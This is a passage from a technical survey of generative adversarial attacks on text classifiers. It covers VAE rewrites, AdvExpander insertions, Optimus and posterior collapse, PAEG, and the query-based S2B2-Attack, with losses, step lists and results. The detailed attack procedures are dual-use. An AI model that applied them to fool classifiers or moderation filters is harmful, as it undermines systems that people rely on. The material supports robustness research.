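where x is a real review of class k and x′ is a generated one that is supposed to belong to it. The discriminator's training raises this value and the generator's training lowers it. A "positive" review full of complaints looks unlike real positive reviews, so the discriminator can learn to reject it. The generator minimises the joint loss

L_joint = L_VAE + φ·L_adv + Σ_k L_disc,k

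L_VAE is the ordinary VAE loss, the negative of the ELBO, and φ sets the weight of the attack. The terms conflict because the VAE loss is lowest when the decoder reproduces the original review, which the victim usually labels correctly. Ren and colleagues first trained the VAE alone, then alternated between updating the discriminators and the generator.

Discriminators are themselves neural classifiers, and they check only whether a text resembles others of its class, not whether it keeps the meaning of the original.

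### Success and speed

Ren and colleagues tested the attack on IMDB and on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film-review sentences that other papers call MR. When the attack rewrote existing reviews, it fooled the victim classifier on 87.1% of the Rotten Tomatoes texts and 92.8% of the IMDB texts, compared with 85.1% and 90.5% for TextBugger.

These small leads don't establish that the VAE attack was stronger. All of the baseline figures, including those for the fast gradient sign method, exactly match the results for a convolutional network in *TextBugger* (2018), the paper that introduced that program. Ren and colleagues probably copied them, in which case the VAE attack and the baselines were tested on separately trained classifiers. The Rotten Tomatoes test set also has only about 1,070 texts, so a gap of two percentage points could be due to chance. TextBugger also worked under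 a tighter constraint, rejecting any text whose sentence-encoder similarity to the original was 0.8 or lower, and it changed only 4.2% of the words in an average IMDB review. Ren and colleagues describe no similarity limit for their attack.

The generator took 0.014 seconds per text, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger and 0.7 for the fast gradient sign method. It runs once per text and never queries the victim. But training took about one hour for Rotten Tomatoes and three for IMDB. The generator saves 0.036 seconds per text over TextBugger, so an attacker would need to produce about 100,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews or 300,000 IMDB reviews to recover the training time. Even that saving is uncertain, because *TextBugger* reports generating hundreds of adversarial texts per second in the white-box setting, or 0.01 seconds or less per text.

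### What the rewrites look like

One of the IMDB examples is a complaint about a film based on an Isabel Allende novel. The original begins "I read the novel some years ago and i liked it a lot", and the rewrite begins "I love the book some years ago and i loved it a lot". Later, "changed everything i liked about the novel" becomes "was thrown everything i expected about the book". Both versions end with "i think it sucks". The victim classifier gave the original a 98% probability of being negative and the rewrite a 94% probability of being positive.

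The rewrite keeps its label, since any reader would see that the reviewer disliked the film, but its meaning has changed. The writer's main complaint, that the film changed the book, has become nonsense, and "read the novel" has become "love the book". Ren and colleagues describe that substitution as fluent, which is hard to accept next to "some years ago".

In a Rotten Tomatoes example, the attack changed "keeps you in your seat" to "makes you feel your seat" in a description of the film's tension, and "are good" to "is magnificent" in a description of two actors as sparring partners. The victim classifier's label changed from positive to negative, although the praise had become stronger.

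Both rewrites keep most of the original wording and replace individual words in place. In the Allende passage, about a quarter of the words differ. So although the decoder was free to restructure the text, in these examples it behaved much like a substitution attack with a looser limit on changes.

The examples may not be typical of the rewrites that produced the reported success rates of 87.1% and 92.8%. For this experiment, Ren and colleagues give the loss weight φ as 9 in their text and examples, but as 5 in their tables of success rates and speeds. In their tests with texts generated from scratch, a larger weight led to more success and less fluent writing. If both values are correct, the rewrites counted in the success rates could be in somewhat better English than the examples.

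### Success without validity

For texts written from scratch, Ren and colleagues generated 50,000 reviews at each of several loss weights. A weight of zero leaves a plain VAE, with success rates of only 10.3% and 20.1%, and every larger weight they tried gave higher rates. They then trained the full attack with and without discriminators and judged the validity of 100 texts from each version. Perplexity here includes the exponential that they leave out:

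| Training | Success rate | Validity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, with discriminators | 90.2% | 75% | about 16 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, without | 94.1% | 15% | about 1,500 |
| IMDB, with discriminators | 93.9% | 73% | about 18 |
| IMDB, without | 94.3% | 12% | about 1,650 |

The version without discriminators has the higher success rate on both datasets, but at most 15% of its Rotten Tomatoes texts can be adversarial examples, because people gave only 15% of them the requested label. With discriminators, at least 65% are adversarial examples, even if every text that the victim labelled as requested was valid. This gap is far too large to be due to chance, even with samples of 100 texts.

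According to Ren and colleagues, the generator learned to put words such as "bad" into reviews that were supposed to be positive, so the victim classifier correctly labelled them negative. Training on the classifier's output rewards a real change of sentiment as much as a deceptive text, and a real change is easier to produce. This problem affects any attack that trains or searches a generator against a classifier. The high perplexity suggests that many of the texts were also barely readable.

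Even with discriminators, about a quarter of the texts were invalid. Ren and colleagues also measured how varied the texts were and used them to retrain the classifier they had attacked.

### AdvExpander

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvExpander*, gave the VAE a smaller job. Their attack leaves every word of the original in place and inserts phrases, and the VAE writes only those phrases. They expected short modifiers to be easier to control than whole texts and to contain fewer grammatical errors. The attack needs the victim's class probabilities but not its weights, and works like this:

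1. **Find places to insert.** A parser analyses the sentence, and handwritten rules pick out phrases that can take an adverb phrase, a prepositional phrase, an appositive or a clause. "The girl", for example, can take a clause after it. The rules skip any type of modifier that the phrase already has.
2. **Rank them.** The program tries some insertions at each place and keeps the three to five places where they hurt the victim most.
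3. **Generate modifiers.** A conditional VAE receives the phrase and the type of modifier, samples a latent vector and writes a modifier.
4. **Search the latent space.** A small network learns which latent vectors produce modifiers that lower the probability of the correct label. Beam search carries the five best texts forward to the next place.
5. **Choose.** If several texts fool the victim, the program returns the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2.

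The small network starts as a copy of the part of the VAE that produces latent vectors for a given phrase. The search trains only this network, since further training of the decoder could make its output less grammatical. It uses REINFORCE, which makes a choice more likely the higher its reward. The reward is roughly −ln P(correct label), which rises from 0.11 to 2.30 as that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A KL penalty keeps the network close to its starting point, where its vectors decode into ordinary modifiers.

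REINFORCE needs only the reward for each text, so it works without gradients from the victim classifier and without Gumbel-softmax. However, Jang and colleagues point out that its gradient estimates are very noisy.

When a task involves pairs of texts, the attack has to preserve the relation between them. If the two questions in a pair are paraphrases, the program inserts the same modifier into both. In one example, both questions were about vehicle accessories that "most people" don't know about. Adding "whom I interviewed" after "most people" in each made BERT label them as different questions.

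Shao and colleagues attacked classifiers on SNLI, on pairs of questions from the website Quora, and on IMDB. RE2 is a network designed for comparing texts. The table gives each victim's accuracy in per cent before and after three attacks:

| Dataset and victim | Before | AdvExpander | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, RE2 | 86.9 | 23.8 | 2.9 | 10.1 |
| SNLI, BERT | 90.7 | 27.2 | 4.4 | 12.8 |
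| SNLI, certified bag-of-words | 79.4 | 21.4 | 8.9 | 17.6 |
| Quora, RE2 | 88.6 | 33.0 | 32.1 | 30.3 |
| Quora, BERT | 91.3 | 44.2 | 38.1 | 36.6 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 90.0 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| IMDB, BERT | 92.0 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 12.1 |
| IMDB, certified convolutional | 79.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

AdvExpander was weaker than both substitution attacks on seven of the eight victims, partly because it makes no attempt when its rules allow no safe insertion. With those cases excluded, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 6.2% on SNLI and 37.1% on the Quora pairs. The insertions lengthened the SNLI texts that fooled BERT from 24 words to 37 on average, but length alone doesn't explain the errors, because BERT was still right on 89.9% of unaltered SNLI texts longer than that.

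Jia and colleagues trained the certified models to withstand every combination of permitted word swaps. For each word, their method takes the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all its permitted replacements. It then calculates, layer by layer, how far the network's output could move if each embedding could lie anywhere in its box. If the label is correct even in the worst case, no combination of permitted swaps can change it. Under attacks limited to those swaps, their IMDB models were 75% accurate, compared with 8% for normally trained models.

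AdvExpander cut the certified IMDB model's accuracy to 6.6%, below the ordinary convolutional network's 10.9%. Shao and colleagues conclude that certified robustness to substitution may not carry over to insertion. They are right, since the guarantee doesn't cover inserted words, but TextFooler, a substitution attack, also cut the certified model's accuracy to 10.0%. TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms per word, while the guarantee covers at most eight, so the experiment mainly shows that the guarantee is narrow.

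There is better evidence that insertion exposes different weaknesses. Shao and colleagues ran two attacks on each text and counted a success if either worked. On the Quora pairs, BERT's accuracy was 32.8% under TextFooler and BERT-Attack together, and 22.7% under AdvExpander and BERT-Attack. The retraining results in *AdvExpander* also support this. After RE2 was trained on 80,000 of TextFooler's texts, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 2.9% to 8.0% under TextFooler, but only from 23.8% to 24.1% under AdvExpander.

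People also labeled most of the expanded texts correctly. For 200 Quora pairs, the majority vote of three online workers matched the official label for 85% of the originals, 80% of AdvExpander's versions and 71.5% of TextFooler's. On IMDB, the figures were 88%, 84.5% and 84%. AdvExpander's reviews scored 2.65 out of 3 for naturalness, close to the originals' 2.69, but its Quora questions scored slightly below TextFooler's for grammar.

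### The missing decoder

Neither attack had a decoder that could reliably rewrite a whole text in good English. Ren and colleagues' GRU started from random word embeddings and was trained on about 8,500 short review sentences in one experiment and 20,000 longer reviews in the other. Shao and colleagues trained their VAE on the much larger Billion Word Benchmark, but its recurrent decoder generated only modifiers. They used GPT-2, a far more fluent model, only to choose among finished texts.

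*Optimus*, also from 2020, used GPT-2 as the decoder. Moraffah and Liu later perturbed the latent vector of a complete text, as Zhao, Dua and Singh had done in 2017.

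## How can BERT and a variational autoencoder be joined, and what does PAEG do with them?

Ren and colleagues could vary a review by changing its latent vector, but their small recurrent decoder produced poor English. GPT-2 generates fluent text, but each word depends only on the words before it, so an attacker can't change the whole sentence by adjusting a single setting. BERT can summarise a sentence as a vector but has no decoder to turn the vector back into text.

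When a language model is joined to a VAE, the latent vector determines roughly what the sentence is about and what form it takes, and the language model chooses words that make good English. *Optimus* compares the latent vector to an outline of the sentence. An attacker can change the vector and leave the wording to the language model.

BERT can take at least three roles in a generator that uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). It can be the encoder, with another language model as the decoder. BERT then only encodes the original text, so the fluency has to come from the decoder. It can also fill gaps in a sentence, with a latent vector guiding its choice of words. Or it can stay outside the VAE and filter the sentences that the VAE generates.

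### BERT as the encoder

*Optimus*, which Microsoft researchers released in 2020, joins a BERT with 110 million parameters to a GPT-2 of about the same size. A sentence passes through the model like this:

1. BERT reads the sentence with a special marker in front of it. At the marker's position, BERT's last layer produces 768 numbers that serve as a summary of the sentence.
2. A learned matrix compresses the summary into a latent vector, which had 32 dimensions in the tests described below. The program adds Gaussian noise, as in any VAE.
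3. Two more matrices convert the latent vector into forms that GPT-2 can use.
4. GPT-2 writes a sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The probability of the sentence is

p(x|z) = p(x₁|z) · p(x₂|x₁, z) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂, z) · …

which is the formula for ordinary GPT-2 with z added to every step. BERT and GPT-2 split words differently, so the program keeps two versions of each training sentence. BERT reads one, and GPT-2 learns to write the other.

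GPT-2 has no input for the latent vector z, so *Optimus* adds one in two ways. The memory method uses attention, the mechanism by which each layer of GPT-2 takes a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions in the text. A matrix expands z into 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers, which form one vector for each of the 12 layers. Each layer can then attend to its vector as if it were another position in the text. The embedding method converts z into 768 numbers and adds them to the embedding of every token.

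In tests on Yelp reviews and newspaper text, the memory method reconstructed sentences much better than the embedding method. *Optimus* uses both because the combination did slightly better than the memory method alone. The paper attributes the memory method's advantage to z being available at every layer, rather than only at the input and output as in the embedding method. The memory method also leaves GPT-2's word embeddings unchanged.

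The researchers trained the joined model on about two million Wikipedia sentences of up to 64 tokens, which took around 50 hours per pass on eight graphics processors. The loss was

L = reconstruction loss + β · KL

with β going through ten identical cycles. For the first half of each cycle β was 0, so the model trained as a plain autoencoder, apart from the noise. Over the next quarter β rose to 1, and it stayed there for the last quarter. To adapt the model to a new collection of texts, the researchers ran one more cycle over a single pass through the data.

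### Posterior collapse

This schedule is meant to prevent posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores the latent vector. In *Optimus*, collapse would make the encoder useless and leave GPT-2 generating text on its own.

Collapse happens because the VAE's objective penalizes storing information in the latent vector z. Each nat of KL divergence lowers the objective by one nat, so using z is worthwhile only if it improves reconstruction by at least as much. The better the decoder predicts words from the preceding ones, the less z can improve reconstruction. In the newspaper test by Bowman and colleagues, z added a KL penalty of 2 nats and reduced the reconstruction loss by only 1. When they hid all the preceding words from the decoder, the penalty was 15 nats, but z reduced the reconstruction loss by 25, from 135 to 110.

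Early training makes collapse more likely. At first z is mostly noise, so the decoder does better by ignoring it and learning common word sequences. Once the decoder ignores z, almost no gradient reaches the encoder, so the encoder can't learn to make z useful.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derived a threshold for posterior collapse. It occurs when the variance of the noise assumed in the decoder's output exceeds the variance of the data in their most variable direction. They conclude that collapse isn't merely a failure of the training procedure. Their threshold applies to decoders that output numbers with Gaussian noise, so it doesn't directly predict when a model like GPT-2 will ignore z. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes collapse as gradual, with the KL term pushing the less informative dimensions towards a standard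 deviation of 1, where they carry no information, while the others stay active. According to that paper, some collapse occurs in most practical training runs.

### Preventing collapse

The cycles in *Optimus* repeat KL annealing, which Ren and colleagues also used. Bowman and colleagues often saw the KL divergence rise sharply while the penalty on it was small, fall sharply as the penalty grew, and then rise slowly as the encoder learned to encode information more efficiently. Annealing alone often isn't enough. According to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), the KL divergence still ends up at zero unless the training also uses word dropout or stops early.

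In most of their later experiments, Bowman and colleagues used word dropout to hide 75% of the preceding words from the decoder. This remedy is awkward for a VAE with GPT-2 as its decoder, because it removes the context that GPT-2 needs to generate good text.

*Optimus* instead sets a minimum KL divergence for each dimension of the latent vector, replacing the KL term with

Σᵢ max(λ, KLᵢ)

With λ = 0.5, a dimension with a KL divergence of 0.3 counts as 0.5, so reducing it to zero would not lower the KL penalty. Over 32 dimensions, the encoder can use 16 nats without increasing that penalty. The trained models used about that much, between 15.1 and 17.5 nats on four text collections.

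The minimum has a loophole, however. If the encoder gave every sentence a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in all 32 dimensions, the KL divergence would be 16 nats, but z would contain no information about the sentence. A better check is mutual information, which measures how much z reveals about which sentence it came from. A value of m nats is enough to pick out one sentence from about eᵐ equally likely ones. *Optimus* includes these results for newspaper text, with the LSTM figures taken from earlier papers:

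| Model | KL divergence (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM VAE, annealed once | 0 | 0 | 101.4 |
| LSTM VAE, annealed in cycles | 1.37 | 1.27 | 108.8 |
| *Optimus*, λ = 0.05 | 4.88 | 3.78 | 23.6 |
| *Optimus*, λ = 0.5 | 15.72 | 7.64 | 26.7 |
| *Optimus*, λ = 1 | 28.50 | 8.18 | 35.5 |
| GPT-2 without a latent vector | – | – | 24.2 |

The LSTM VAE that was annealed once collapsed completely. In *Optimus*, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.5 increased the number of sentences distinguishable from z from about 44 to about 2,100, but it also raised perplexity. *Optimus* had lower perplexity than GPT-2 on three of the four collections, but on one of those three, only with settings that stored less in z. An attacker who wants more control over the sentence therefore has to accept somewhat less fluent text.

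The paper attributes much of its success in avoiding collapse to training on a large body of text. The minimum probably accounts for a good deal of it, because an earlier LSTM VAE with a similar minimum reached 5.31 nats of mutual information on the same data without BERT or GPT-2. That earlier model's perplexity was 96.9, so the large language models made a much bigger difference to fluency than to avoiding collapse.

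### What collapse does to an attack

Suppose an attacker draws 20 latent vectors for a headline, and each resulting rewrite has an independent 10% chance of fooling the victim classifier. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the generator has collapsed and always picks the most probable word, all 20 vectors produce the same rewrite, and the chance remains 10%.

A collapse would be worse in *Optimus*, because GPT-2 receives information about the original headline only through z. Every headline would then get the same rewrite. A decoder that is also given the original words could still write a paraphrase, but only one for each headline.

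Choosing words at random would restore some variety, but the attacker couldn't control it. Changing the latent variable z would have no effect on the text or the victim model's output, so an attack that searches the latent space, such as Moraffah and Liu's S2B2-Attack, would have no feedback to guide its search.

A partial posterior collapse would leave the attacker with fewer useful directions for changing the text. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes reduced diversity as the main symptom of collapse, although its experiments were on images.

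A generator can also lose variety without collapsing. Tirotta and Lodi tuned the decoder of *Optimus* by reinforcement learning, with a reward for resembling real sentences. Under many of the rewards they tried, the sentences got better but less varied. They balanced quality and variety by penalising tokens that the decoder chose with too much confidence. An attacker who tuned a decoder to fool a classifier could well lose variety too, since repeating one successful trick would earn a high reward.

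### How far the latent vector preserves the text

Even without collapse, a 32-dimensional vector can't hold everything in a long text. With λ = 0.5, *Optimus* stored 16.4 nats for SNLI captions of about 11 words and 15.1 nats for Yelp reviews of about 95 words, or roughly 1.5 nats per word for the captions and 0.16 for the reviews. The text lengths are inferred from the reported losses and perplexities. The model also has difficulty with long or complex sentences, according to the paper. A compact latent vector therefore suits short texts best, and substitution attacks have the fewest options on short texts.

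*Optimus* includes an example of a path between two favourable Yelp reviews. In the starting review, a customer has been to a restaurant a few times and praises the chicken and waffles. One tenth of the way along the path, the customer has been going there for years and praises the chicken fried rice. Both versions are clearly positive, so the altered version would be a valid rewrite in an attack on a sentiment classifier. It would be a poor paraphrase by any stricter standard, because the customer now describes a different meal.

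Arithmetic on latent vectors changes a sentence even more. The researchers took the difference between the vectors for "a girl makes a silly face" and "two soccer players are playing soccer" and added it to the vector for "a boy is taking a bath", which produced a vector that decoded to "two baseball players are at the baseball diamond". The new sentence has the plural subject and the sporting theme, but it no longer mentions the bath. This is evidence that z controls broad features of a sentence, and it shows why an attacker has to keep changes to z small.

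*Optimus* could also write Yelp reviews with a requested sentiment. A small network trained on the latent space produced vectors for positive or negative reviews, and a classifier's label matched the requested sentiment 99.8% of the time. But "love the fresh staff as well!" appears among both the positive and the negative examples in the paper. A matching label is also weak evidence for an attacker, since an attack aims to make a classifier's labels unreliable.

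### Language-model VAEs since Optimus

*Optimus* was unusual in 2020 because it used pre-trained language models as both encoder and decoder. By 2026 this was common, according to *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), and most such VAEs still had a Gaussian prior.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) gives a newer example of why the variational part is needed. Its plain autoencoder reconstructed text almost perfectly, but a tiny change to the latent vector could make it produce a completely unrelated passage. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an attacker's small step in the latent space will produce a similar text. Variational training and extra noise made the space smoother.

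A VAE can also use BERT's training task without using BERT itself. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes a text VAE trained with a BERT loss in addition to the usual reconstruction and KL terms. The extra loss is meant to stop the encoder from losing the meaning of a text while the decoder memorises its wording.

### BERT as a gap-filler

A masked language model can serve as the decoder by filling gaps in the original sentence, guided by a latent vector. The attacker masks some words, draws a vector and has the model fill the gaps, then repeats this with new vectors to get other versions of the sentence.

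The latent vector helps because masked language models choose words independently when they fill several gaps at once. *Variational Masked Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Schwing and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a sentence to be completed with a two-word poker hand, such as "high card", "two pair", "full house" or "straight flush". If the model gives each first word and each second word a probability of 1/4, there are 16 equally likely combinations, and 12 are wrong, such as "full flush". If a latent vector already specifies one hand, the model can fill both gaps independently and the words will still match.

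Zhang and colleagues write the probability of two words xᵢ and xⱼ, given the visible text v, as

p(xᵢ, xⱼ | v) = ∫ p(xᵢ | v, z) · p(xⱼ | v, z) · p(z) dz

The two words are independent for any fixed z, but averaging over z makes them depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial two-digit sequences in which the second digit had to be one higher than the first, with 9 followed by 0. An ordinary model filling both positions at once produced a valid pair 10% of the time, compared with 93% for a model with a latent vector. Both models were almost always right when they filled the positions one after the other, so the latent vector mainly replaces the slower method of filling one gap at a time. The gain was much smaller on real text, where Zhang and colleagues describe their results as on par with earlier work.

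Control over variety may be the more useful property for an attacker. The program draws one latent vector, z, for the whole text and then fills each gap with the most probable word, so any difference between two versions of the same masked sentence comes from z. The attacker can search for a vector that produces the right combination of changes, whereas a greedy substitution attack chooses one word at a time.

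BERT can also write a whole text in this way. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that training a BERT-like model with a randomly varying share of masked words turns it into a generator. In this method, called masked diffusion, the program starts with only masks, has the model predict all the words, keeps a few of them and repeats until no masks are left.

Models used latent vectors to guide the filling of missing words before masked diffusion. In 2015, Bowman and colleagues restored missing words with their LSTM VAE by alternating between estimating the latent vector z from the current text and filling the gaps from z. They found the VAE's suggestions more varied and plausible than those of an ordinary language model. *Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) also treats a single latent vector as the common cause of all the masked words.

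Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues (2026) combine the gap-filling role with the encoder role in *DiLaDiff*. BERT encodes the text, another network compresses BERT's output into a latent representation, and a pre-trained masked diffusion model generates the text from it. They found that the latent representation improved the quality of generated text and made generation seven times faster. DiLaDiff isn't strictly a VAE, because it uses noise and random masking instead of the KL term.

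Their representation also grows with the text. Reconstruction improved as they enlarged it, then levelled off at about half the length of the text (512 positions for 1,024 tokens). A variable-length representation avoids the limited capacity of a single vector, but it would give an attacker a far larger space to search. Neither Lemercier and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues designed their models to attack classifiers.

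Gap-filling has a weakness for attacks on short texts. If the attacker masks one word of a ten-word headline, the other nine already narrow down the choice, so the latent vector has little effect on it. This may encourage collapse. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) reports that a VAE ignored its latent space when the decoder could also get information about the original sentence from its starting state. The visible words in a masked headline also give the decoder such information.

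Masking more words gives z more influence. Lemercier and colleagues argue that their latent representation is most important when few words are visible. But the visible words keep the rewrite close to the original, so masking more of them makes rewrites more varied but risks changing the meaning. If each mask stands for one token, the rewrite has the same number of tokens as the original, and the unmasked words stay in place. Unless the attacker masks nearly everything, the result is closer to a coordinated substitution attack than to a full paraphrase.

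### BERT as a filter

The simplest way to combine the models is to train the VAE separately, use it to generate many candidates, and use BERT to reject the bad ones. BERT can score a candidate's fluency by masking each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities it assigns to the masked words. It can also compare each candidate with the original text and reject those that differ too much. AdvExpander uses GPT-2 in a similar way, to choose the most fluent of several texts that fool the victim model.

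No gradient has to pass between BERT and the VAE, so the attacker can replace either one without retraining the other. But BERT only filters the VAE's sentences and can't improve them. If only one in 50 of the VAE's candidates is fluent and close to the original, the attacker needs about 50 candidates for each usable rewrite. If the VAE has collapsed, its candidates will all be much the same. Filtering by BERT's fluency scores also won't reliably remove rewrites that reverse the meaning.

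### PAEG

*Towards Polymorphic Adversarial Examples Generation for Short Text* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes PAEG (Polymorphic Adversarial Examples Generation) as a generative attack that combines BERT with a variational autoencoder. Liang, Lin and colleagues presented it at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, in June 2023. It is unrelated to the *PAEG* of Wan and colleagues (2022), which replaces phrases to make machine translation more robust.

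Liang and colleagues give two reasons why word substitution works poorly on short texts. Replacing a word is more likely to change the meaning of a short text than of a long one. A short text also has few words to replace, so it is hard for the attack to succeed and for the text to stay natural and fluent.

The TextFooler results support the point about meaning, since its altered single sentences were less similar to the originals than its altered full reviews were. The point about success holds mainly when the number of changes is strictly limited.

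A generator can reorder a sentence or change its length, so it isn't limited by the shortage of replaceable words, but it can still change the meaning. The VAE attack by Ren and colleagues turned "read the novel" into "love the book", and a small step in the latent space of *Optimus* changed what a customer had eaten. Liang and colleagues' first objection to substitution therefore also applies to VAE rewrites, perhaps more strongly, since a rewrite can change every word at once.

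Liang and colleagues call the attack "polymorphic" because it produces adversarial examples "with different forms". In computer security, the same term describes malware that changes its code from copy to copy but does the same thing each time. Given the made-up headline "Shares fall as oil prices rise", a substitution attack might return "Shares drop as oil prices climb". A polymorphic attack in the full sense could also return "Costlier oil drags stocks down" and "Stock markets slip after crude jumps". Adding the first version to a classifier's training data may not protect it against the other two.

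Liang and colleagues also claim that PAEG significantly improves the attack success rate on two popular datasets. Their abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the datasets, the victim classifiers or the attacks used for comparison. The size of the improvement is unknown, and so is how often people gave the rewrites the original label. Judging the claim requires both, because a generator allowed to change a whole headline has an obvious advantage over a substitution attack allowed to change one word. Ren and colleagues' generator had its highest success rates when most of its texts were invalid.

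The PAEG abstract doesn't describe the architecture or the training loss. BERT could be an encoder, a gap-filler or a filter, and the meaning of "different forms" depends on which. If BERT is the encoder and a free-running decoder such as GPT-2 generates the text, the rewrites could differ from the original in structure and length. If BERT fills a few gaps, the rewrites would keep most of the original's structure. If BERT filters the VAE's output, they could only be as varied as that output.

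## How does an attack search the latent space of a BERT-based autoencoder?

Moraffah and Liu published a complete algorithm for their S2B2-Attack (Score-based Sentence-level BlackBox Attack) in March 2024. The attack searches the latent space of Optimus, a VAE with a BERT encoder and a GPT-2 decoder, for a paraphrase that the victim classifier mislabels.

S2B2-Attack uses the victim model's class probabilities to guide its search of the latent space, so even failed rewrites can show which direction is promising. The 2017 latent-space search by Zhao, Dua and Singh used only the victim's labels, which didn't indicate where to look next after a failed rewrite.

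### The steps of S2B2-Attack

Before attacking, Moraffah and Liu fine-tune *Optimus* for one pass over the dataset's training texts. The attack on a single text then works like this:

1. BERT encodes the text as a latent vector z.
2. The program draws 20 noise vectors δ from a Gaussian with mean μ and a variance of 1 in every dimension, and adds each of them to z.
3. GPT-2 decodes the 20 vectors z + δ into 20 rewrites.
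4. The program submits the rewrites to the victim classifier and receives class probabilities for each.
5. It computes a loss for each rewrite. The loss is low if the rewrite fools the victim and resembles the original.
6. From the 20 losses, it estimates which change in μ would lower the average loss, and moves μ a small step in that direction.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 up to 50 times, which takes at most 50 × 20 = 1,000 queries.

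The attacker then draws adversarial examples from the final distribution. The search changes only μ. The encoder and decoder weights stay fixed, and so does the variance, which Moraffah and Liu could also have learned but fixed for simplicity. The learned μ applies to only one text, so each new text needs up to 1,000 new queries, whereas Ren and colleagues' trained generator needed none.

BERT runs only once per text, in step 1, and predicts no masked words. GPT-2 generates every word of the rewrite, so S2B2-Attack has little in common with BERT-Attack and BAE.

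### The margin loss and the similarity penalty

If y is the correct class and F_i(x′) is the probability that the victim gives to class i for the rewrite x′, the loss is

L = max{0, ln F_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} ln F_i(x′)} + λ·D(x, x′)

The first term is a margin loss, the natural log of the correct class's probability divided by that of the most probable wrong class, with a minimum of zero. With two classes, it is 3.89 when the victim model gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, 0.85 when the probability is 0.70, and zero at 0.50 or below. With the four topics of AG News, the most probable wrong class can be any of the three wrong topics. If the correct topic is "business" and the victim model gives it 0.60 and "world" 0.30, the loss is ln(0.60/0.30), or 0.69.

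Once the wrong class gets the highest score, the margin loss stays at zero, so making the victim more confident in its error doesn't reduce the loss further. Ren and colleagues' loss, −ln P(wrong class), keeps falling as that confidence rises. Moraffah and Liu list as a limitation that their attack doesn't try to produce confident errors. The advantage is that once a rewrite fools the victim, the search only has to reduce the similarity penalty.

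That penalty, D, is one minus the BERTScore:

D(x, x′) = 1 − Σᵢ wᵢ · maxⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)

Here uᵢ is a language model's contextual embedding of the i-th token in the original, and vⱼ is the embedding of the j-th token in the rewrite. The weights wᵢ sum to 1 and are larger for rarer tokens. Suppose the original is "terrible service", with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the best matches in the rewrite have similarities of 0.80 and 0.95. The BERTScore is then 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.845, and the penalty is 0.155.

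The sum runs over the tokens of the original, so the penalty mainly affects rewrites that leave something out. A rewrite that adds a new claim gets only a small penalty as long as every original token still has a close match.

The weight λ sets how much similarity counts. With λ = 1, the penalty can hardly exceed 1, while lowering the victim's probability for the correct class from 0.98 to 0.95 reduces the margin by 0.95. A rewrite that lowers the victim's confidence only slightly can therefore score well even if it loses much of its similarity to the original. A larger λ keeps the search closer to the original meaning, but it also favours rewrites that the victim still classifies correctly.

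Moraffah and Liu measured this trade-off by attacking RoBERTa with λ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. As λ increased, the attack succeeded less often and similarity rose. They considered 0.5 and 1 the best compromise. They measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder instead of BERTScore so that the attack wasn't judged by the same measure it optimised.

### Natural evolution strategies

The program needs the gradient of the average loss to move μ in the right direction. It can't use Gumbel-softmax, as Ren and colleagues did, because that method requires the victim model's weights.

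S2B2-Attack uses natural evolution strategies, a family of methods for optimizing a function that one can evaluate but not differentiate. These methods draw a batch of points from a distribution, evaluate each one, and shift the distribution towards better results (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, *Natural Evolution Strategies*, 2011). The average loss over rewrites decoded from a Gaussian of latent vectors changes smoothly as the Gaussian moves, even though the wording decoded from a single vector changes in jumps as that vector moves.

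In one dimension, let L(δ) be the loss of the rewrite decoded from z + δ, and let p(δ|μ) be the probability density of the noise. The average loss is

J(μ) = ∫ L(δ) · p(δ|μ) dδ

The mean μ appears only in the density, so differentiating J doesn't require the derivative of L:

dJ/dμ = ∫ L(δ) · (dp/dμ) dδ

The derivative of any positive function equals the function times the derivative of its logarithm, so dp/dμ = p · d(ln p)/dμ. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the derivative of the log-density is (δ − μ)/σ². Substituting this turns the integral into an average, which the program can estimate from n samples:

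dJ/dμ = E[L(δ) · (δ − μ)/σ²] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ · (δᵢ − μ)/σ²

Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and the program draws four noise values:

| Noise | Loss of the rewrite | Noise × loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | −2.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The products add up to −1.85, so the estimated gradient is −1.85/4, or about −0.46. The average loss falls as the mean rises, so the program raises the mean. With the step size of 0.01 that Moraffah and Liu used, the new mean is 0.0046.

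The program repeats this calculation for each dimension of the latent vector, using the same losses. More dimensions therefore don't require more queries per round, but they make the estimate less reliable. AdvExpander's REINFORCE training uses the same mathematical trick to adjust a network's weights, whereas S2B2-Attack adjusts a single vector.

The word "natural" refers to a correction to this gradient. Wierstra and colleagues found the plain gradient unstable when the method also learns σ. Locating an optimum precisely requires a small σ, but a small σ makes the updates larger, so the search overshoots. Their natural gradient scales each step by how much the step changes the distribution. For the mean of a Gaussian with fixed σ, this multiplies the plain gradient by σ². S2B2-Attack keeps σ at 1, so the correction makes no difference.

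### From images to text

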